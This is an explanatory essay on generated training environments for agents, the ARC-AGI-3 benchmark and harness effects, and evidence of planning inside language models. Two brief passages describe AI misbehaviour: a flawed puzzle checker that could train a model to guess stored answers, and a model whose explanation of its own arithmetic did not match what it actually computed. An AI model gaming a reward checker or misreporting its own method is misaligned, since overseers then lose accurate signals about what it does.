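The best-known picture of OMNI-EPIC's variety, a map of 200 generation steps ranging from ball games to deliveries, comes from a run in which no agent trained. Faldor and colleagues assumed that every task had been solved. The tasks were significantly more diverse than those generated without the archive or the judgements of interest. The evidence on learning comes from five short runs, in which each agent was a specialist and the automatic test of success agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues say that they offer no evidence of generalisation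 between tasks.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a large neural network that generates a world frame by frame as the player moves through it, rather than writing code for it. It starts from a text description or an opening image. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that DeepMind placed in some of these worlds. The agent is a version of the company's Gemini language model, which its developers trained further on recorded play, mostly by people, from seven commercial games and three research environments. It watches the screen, writes out its reasoning, and operates a keyboard and mouse.

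DeepMind measured SIMA 2's performance in two games held out of its training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where the agent faced 50 set tasks. DeepMind assessed the agent only qualitatively in Genie 3's photorealistic worlds, so those tests show that it can act sensibly in unfamiliar scenery but provide no success rate to compare with other results.

Genie 3's worlds vary with the prompt, regardless of the agent's skill. The system could instead respond to the learner through a second Gemini model, which sets tasks while a third scores the attempts. According to *SIMA 2*, the agent can use these scores to learn new skills in a new environment without human demonstrations. The combination is so far, as DeepMind puts it, a hint of agents that could keep learning forever in endless new worlds.

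### Colonists, teachers and climates

Researchers in this field often compare their algorithms to evolution. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version of the algorithm, compares its terrains to natural opportunities such as edible leaves, and its agents to the giraffes and caterpillars that exploit them. The comparison works best for transfers of agents between terrains. An upright walker that evolved among stumps and then took over the flat ground resembles the large-brained birds studied by Fristoe and colleagues, which seem to have evolved large brains in one kind of habitat and then done well in another.

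Niche construction is a weaker analogy for POET. Biologists use the term for animals that alter their own surroundings and so change the selection pressures on their descendants, as beavers do by building dams. A POET walker's success leads to new terrains, but the walker doesn't build them, and POET discards any that would be too hard. Natural environments aren't filtered this way, so a species may die out when it meets impossible conditions, whereas an agent only loses some time on an impossible level.

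PAIRED and ACCEL look more like teaching, since they match the difficulty of a task to the learner, as some animal parents and helpers do. Meerkats, for example, bring young pups dead or disabled scorpions and older pups live ones. OMNI-EPIC is closer to human culture. Faldor and colleagues compare its archive to the scientific literature, which researchers check before they claim a new idea.

Random sampling is therefore the nearest thing here to Potts's changing climate, and its good results are mildly encouraging for his hypothesis. They suggest that conditions need not suit the learner's ability, as long as enough of them happen to be learnable. (The XLand agents did much worse without their filters, so this can't hold for every range of tasks.)

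### Whether these agents plan

The studies of POET, PAIRED, ACCEL and Kinetix evaluate agents mainly by what they can solve, which reveals little about how they solve it. POET's walkers react to their sensors with a small network and no memory, so they are unlikely to plan. The left-hand rule explains much of what ACCEL's agents did in large mazes. A better test for these agents would be to return them to the start after they find the goal, with their memory intact. An agent that had learned the layout and could plan would avoid the dead ends on its second trip, while a wall-follower would enter them again.

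The Kinetix car is a stronger candidate, because backing away from a goal looks like foresight. But the agent sees the whole scene, so one fixed rule could in principle cover every level, and the 5% success rate might come from an agent that sometimes rolls backwards for other reasons. Researchers could test whether the car backs up further when the gap is wider. A well-tuned rule could also use the gap's width, though, so they would still need to look inside the network for a prediction of the jump, as others did with box routes in Sokoban.

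SIMA 2 forms multi-step plans and can describe them in words. However, it began as a Gemini model that could already reason, and its developers mixed Gemini's original training data into the new training to preserve that ability. Its plans are therefore poor evidence that varied worlds produce planning. To find out what the games contributed, DeepMind would have to compare agents that started from the same model and trained on different numbers of games.

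## Language-model agents and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 could reason before it played its first training game, and every agent that runs on a language model has a similar head start. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, then practises tasks for reward. In 2025 and 2026, developers made these tasks much more varied. By autumn 2026, the best models could work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, but it is hard to tell how much the varied practice contributed.

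### Generated puzzles

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. Correct answers earn a reward, so training makes the reasoning that led to them more likely. Generators can supply the problems, an idea that *TRON* (2026) traces to earlier work on procedural generation. *TRON* adds 520 environments for puzzles with pictures.

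*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 problem generators for subjects such as algebra, logic and graph theory, each with its own checker and adjustable difficulty. Enigmata (2025) has 36 families of puzzle, including Minesweeper and Sudoku. *SynLogic* (2025) covers 35 tasks and uses existing models to set their range of difficulty. The upper limit is the hardest setting at which a strong reasoning model solves a problem at least once in ten attempts, and the lower limit is the easiest setting at which ordinary chat models fail at least half the time. Like XLand's filters, this removes impossible and trivial tasks, but the limits don't change as the learner improves.

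The number of families somewhat overstates the variety. According to the breakdown in *SAT-RL* (2026), Enigmata's test set includes two kinds of Sudoku, two kinds of skyscraper puzzle, and the eight, nine, fifteen and sixteen puzzles. The last four account for 240 of its 1,901 problems.

Checkers can also be wrong. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the checker in two Enigmata families accepted only one stored solution, although others were valid. A model trained on these puzzles loses reward for correct answers and could learn to guess the stored solution. The researchers removed the crosswords, which were worse because they contained made-up filler letters.

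In Enigmata, the model sees the whole puzzle and gives a single answer. As in Sokoban, it may have to reason ahead, but it has nothing to discover by acting.

### Do more environments help?

Tasks in agent environments take many steps, such as repairing software, querying a database or changing an airline booking, and the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train its V3.2 model. In DeepSeek's own comparison, training on generated agent tasks improved the model's results on several tool-use tests, while training only on programming and search did not.

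*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three things that researchers call "environment scaling": collecting more attempts in the same environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules.

The cleanest evidence comes from *RLVE* (2025), which trained four models on collections of environments of different sizes, with the same set-up each time, and tested them on 50 environments held out of training. All four models did better when the collection was larger. A shortage of data doesn't explain the result, because even one generator can produce unlimited problems. The test was also harder than Procgen's, because the unseen environments were new kinds of problem, not just new levels of a familiar game.

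*Agent-World* (2026) covers a much wider range. As the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Scores on web search rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of that gain. The first 500 environments improved the average more than the next 1,500 or so.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but its evidence is weak. Three models improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85, with a smaller gain from the second increase. However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if returns were constant.

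Variety can sometimes make up for a smaller amount of data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compares training a model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. The synthetic problems led to better results on mathematics tests, which were not part of the training. But they differed from the real problems in kind as well as in variety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having four environments.

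Based on these studies, varied practice probably helps language models with new tasks that are roughly similar to the ones they practiced. To find out whether a model can adapt to rules it has never encountered, researchers need a test that hides those rules from it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released such a test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games shown to the player as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

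As in AdA's tasks, the rules differ between games but stay the same within each one, and any improvement during play is in-context adaptation. But AdA could see its goal, and its test tasks combined familiar kinds of rules in new ways. In these games, the player must also work out the goal, and the designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

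Designers made the games by hand. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This is similar to how Hubinger and colleagues count kinds of task. The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition.

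The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on tests with members of the public. It paid 486 people to try 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game, and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of its testers finished every level. The claim therefore means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

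The score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as how many levels it finishes. For each completed level l, it is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where $a_l$ is the player's number of actions and $h_l$ is the median number among the people who finished that level. A player that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, so that in a game of five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Someone who finishes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

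By this measure, a model that finished only the tutorial level of every game at the human pace would score about 5% to 7%. The best model at release scored 0.5%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
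| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The scores without a stated harness come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. That score matches Astra's result on the Provider Adapter, so the other high scores may come from similar set-ups and shouldn't be compared with the 62.7% score.

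Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November, scores 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, although it scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which the solver studies a few examples and then gives an answer. A model that can find a rule in given examples evidently can't always find rules by acting.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes each new screen to the model, sends the model's action to the game, and determines how much the model can remember.

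OpenAI found that memory had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

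ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two setups. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
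| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needed hardly any extra reasoning when its memory was intact. Without that memory, more reasoning usually helped, though the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but the model may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, when reasoning was switched off.

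TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if the tests were the same, but its headline goes too far in crediting the 99.9% to the harness. Astra was the same model in both of its runs, and the adapter gave it no information about the games. The adapter supplied memory, which AdA also needed to adapt.

The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer harness for comparing how well models and people adapt to new rules. In that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also tests whether a model writes down the right information.

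Some harnesses do much more than provide memory. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but that the model scored 0% in another game with or without it. The harness's designers had worked with a few of the public games, and their strategies apparently suited only some of the others. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan inside it. Their 99% is a self-reported score on public games, and they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

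Even a perfect score with ordinary memory would leave two doubts about general adaptation. The first is that the games are narrower than they might seem. They all use the same kind of grid, none involves chance, and every level has a definite solution. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

The second doubt is that a developer could generate thousands of imitation games and train a model on them. The model might then recognise types of rule instead of discovering them, like the regression networks trained on few rules. The foundation believes that something similar happened with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour mapping for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but nobody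 can tell from the scores alone what a model was trained on.

### Plans and heuristics inside language models

A language model produces text one piece at a time, so it could in principle write without looking ahead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku looks ahead when it completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity contained features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible endings. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

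This is partial evidence of planning, judged by the conditions that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban. The network represented a future word, and changing that representation changed the words before it. But the experiment doesn't show that the network predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results. The plan also covered only one line of verse.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, add and multiply. They found that individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and that each neuron made some answers slightly more likely. Many such rules combined to produce the correct answer. The researchers found neither the procedure that children learn at school nor a memorised table of answers.

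Anthropic's researchers found something similar in the same model that planned its rhymes. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation described carrying the one. A language model can therefore plan in one task and combine heuristics in another, and its account of its own method may be wrong.

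Both studies examined older models that answered without writing out their reasoning. Newer models can write down a partial result and return to it, so a network made up largely of heuristics could still carry out a long plan of simple steps.

The clearest new evidence from 2026 is in what the models wrote. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 turned some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Astra recorded object positions, inferred rules and intended moves. For a game with adjustable parts, it wrote down a sequence of three changes: extend one part, retract another, then shorten the first.

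These notes are better evidence than the explanation of the sum, because the model wrote them for its own use. On the Standard harness, they were the model's main way to carry a plan from one turn to the next.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote a program to find routes, extended it to cover combat and then the patrols' movements, and wrote another to check its predictions against the game. This meets the definition of planning and includes a world model, and the task resembles the one that Mugan and MacIver set their simulated prey. But the search took place in the code, so we can't tell from it whether the network can search internally. That question is more interesting because Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, where much less of its planning can have taken place in hidden reasoning.

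### Human text came first

Varied environments alone cannot explain the flexibility of these models, because the models learned from human text before they practised in any environment. That text includes descriptions of puzzle games, advice on how to test a hypothesis, and many programs that find routes through mazes. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 leaves out words and familiar symbols, but a model still has its prior knowledge of objects, experiments and code. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the reasoning of current models depends on how well the underlying model knows a subject.

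The studies of environment scaling partly control for this by starting from the same model each time, so differences between the trained versions are due to the later practice. But the model already performs well before that practice. In *Agent-World*, it reached nearly half of its final score with no training environments.

The text that language models are trained on is also a product of human evolution and culture. If Potts is right that unstable habitats made our ancestors versatile, language models may have acquired some of that versatility by imitation, without facing the same conditions. A simulated lizard or an XLand agent has no human text to imitate.

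StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, gives a rough idea of what an agent can do without language. It was a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying many promising actions until something worked. Those games differ from the later private set, so its score isn't comparable with Opus 4.6's 0.5%. StochasticGoose also lacked the varied training that XLand agents received.

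The private games would be well suited to comparing copies of one model trained on different numbers of environments, a comparison that SIMA 2 still lacks. The training would have to exclude anything that looks like a grid game, and every copy would need the same harness. A network trained on the same environments without any text would be a useful second comparison, although that network might learn too little to finish a tutorial level.
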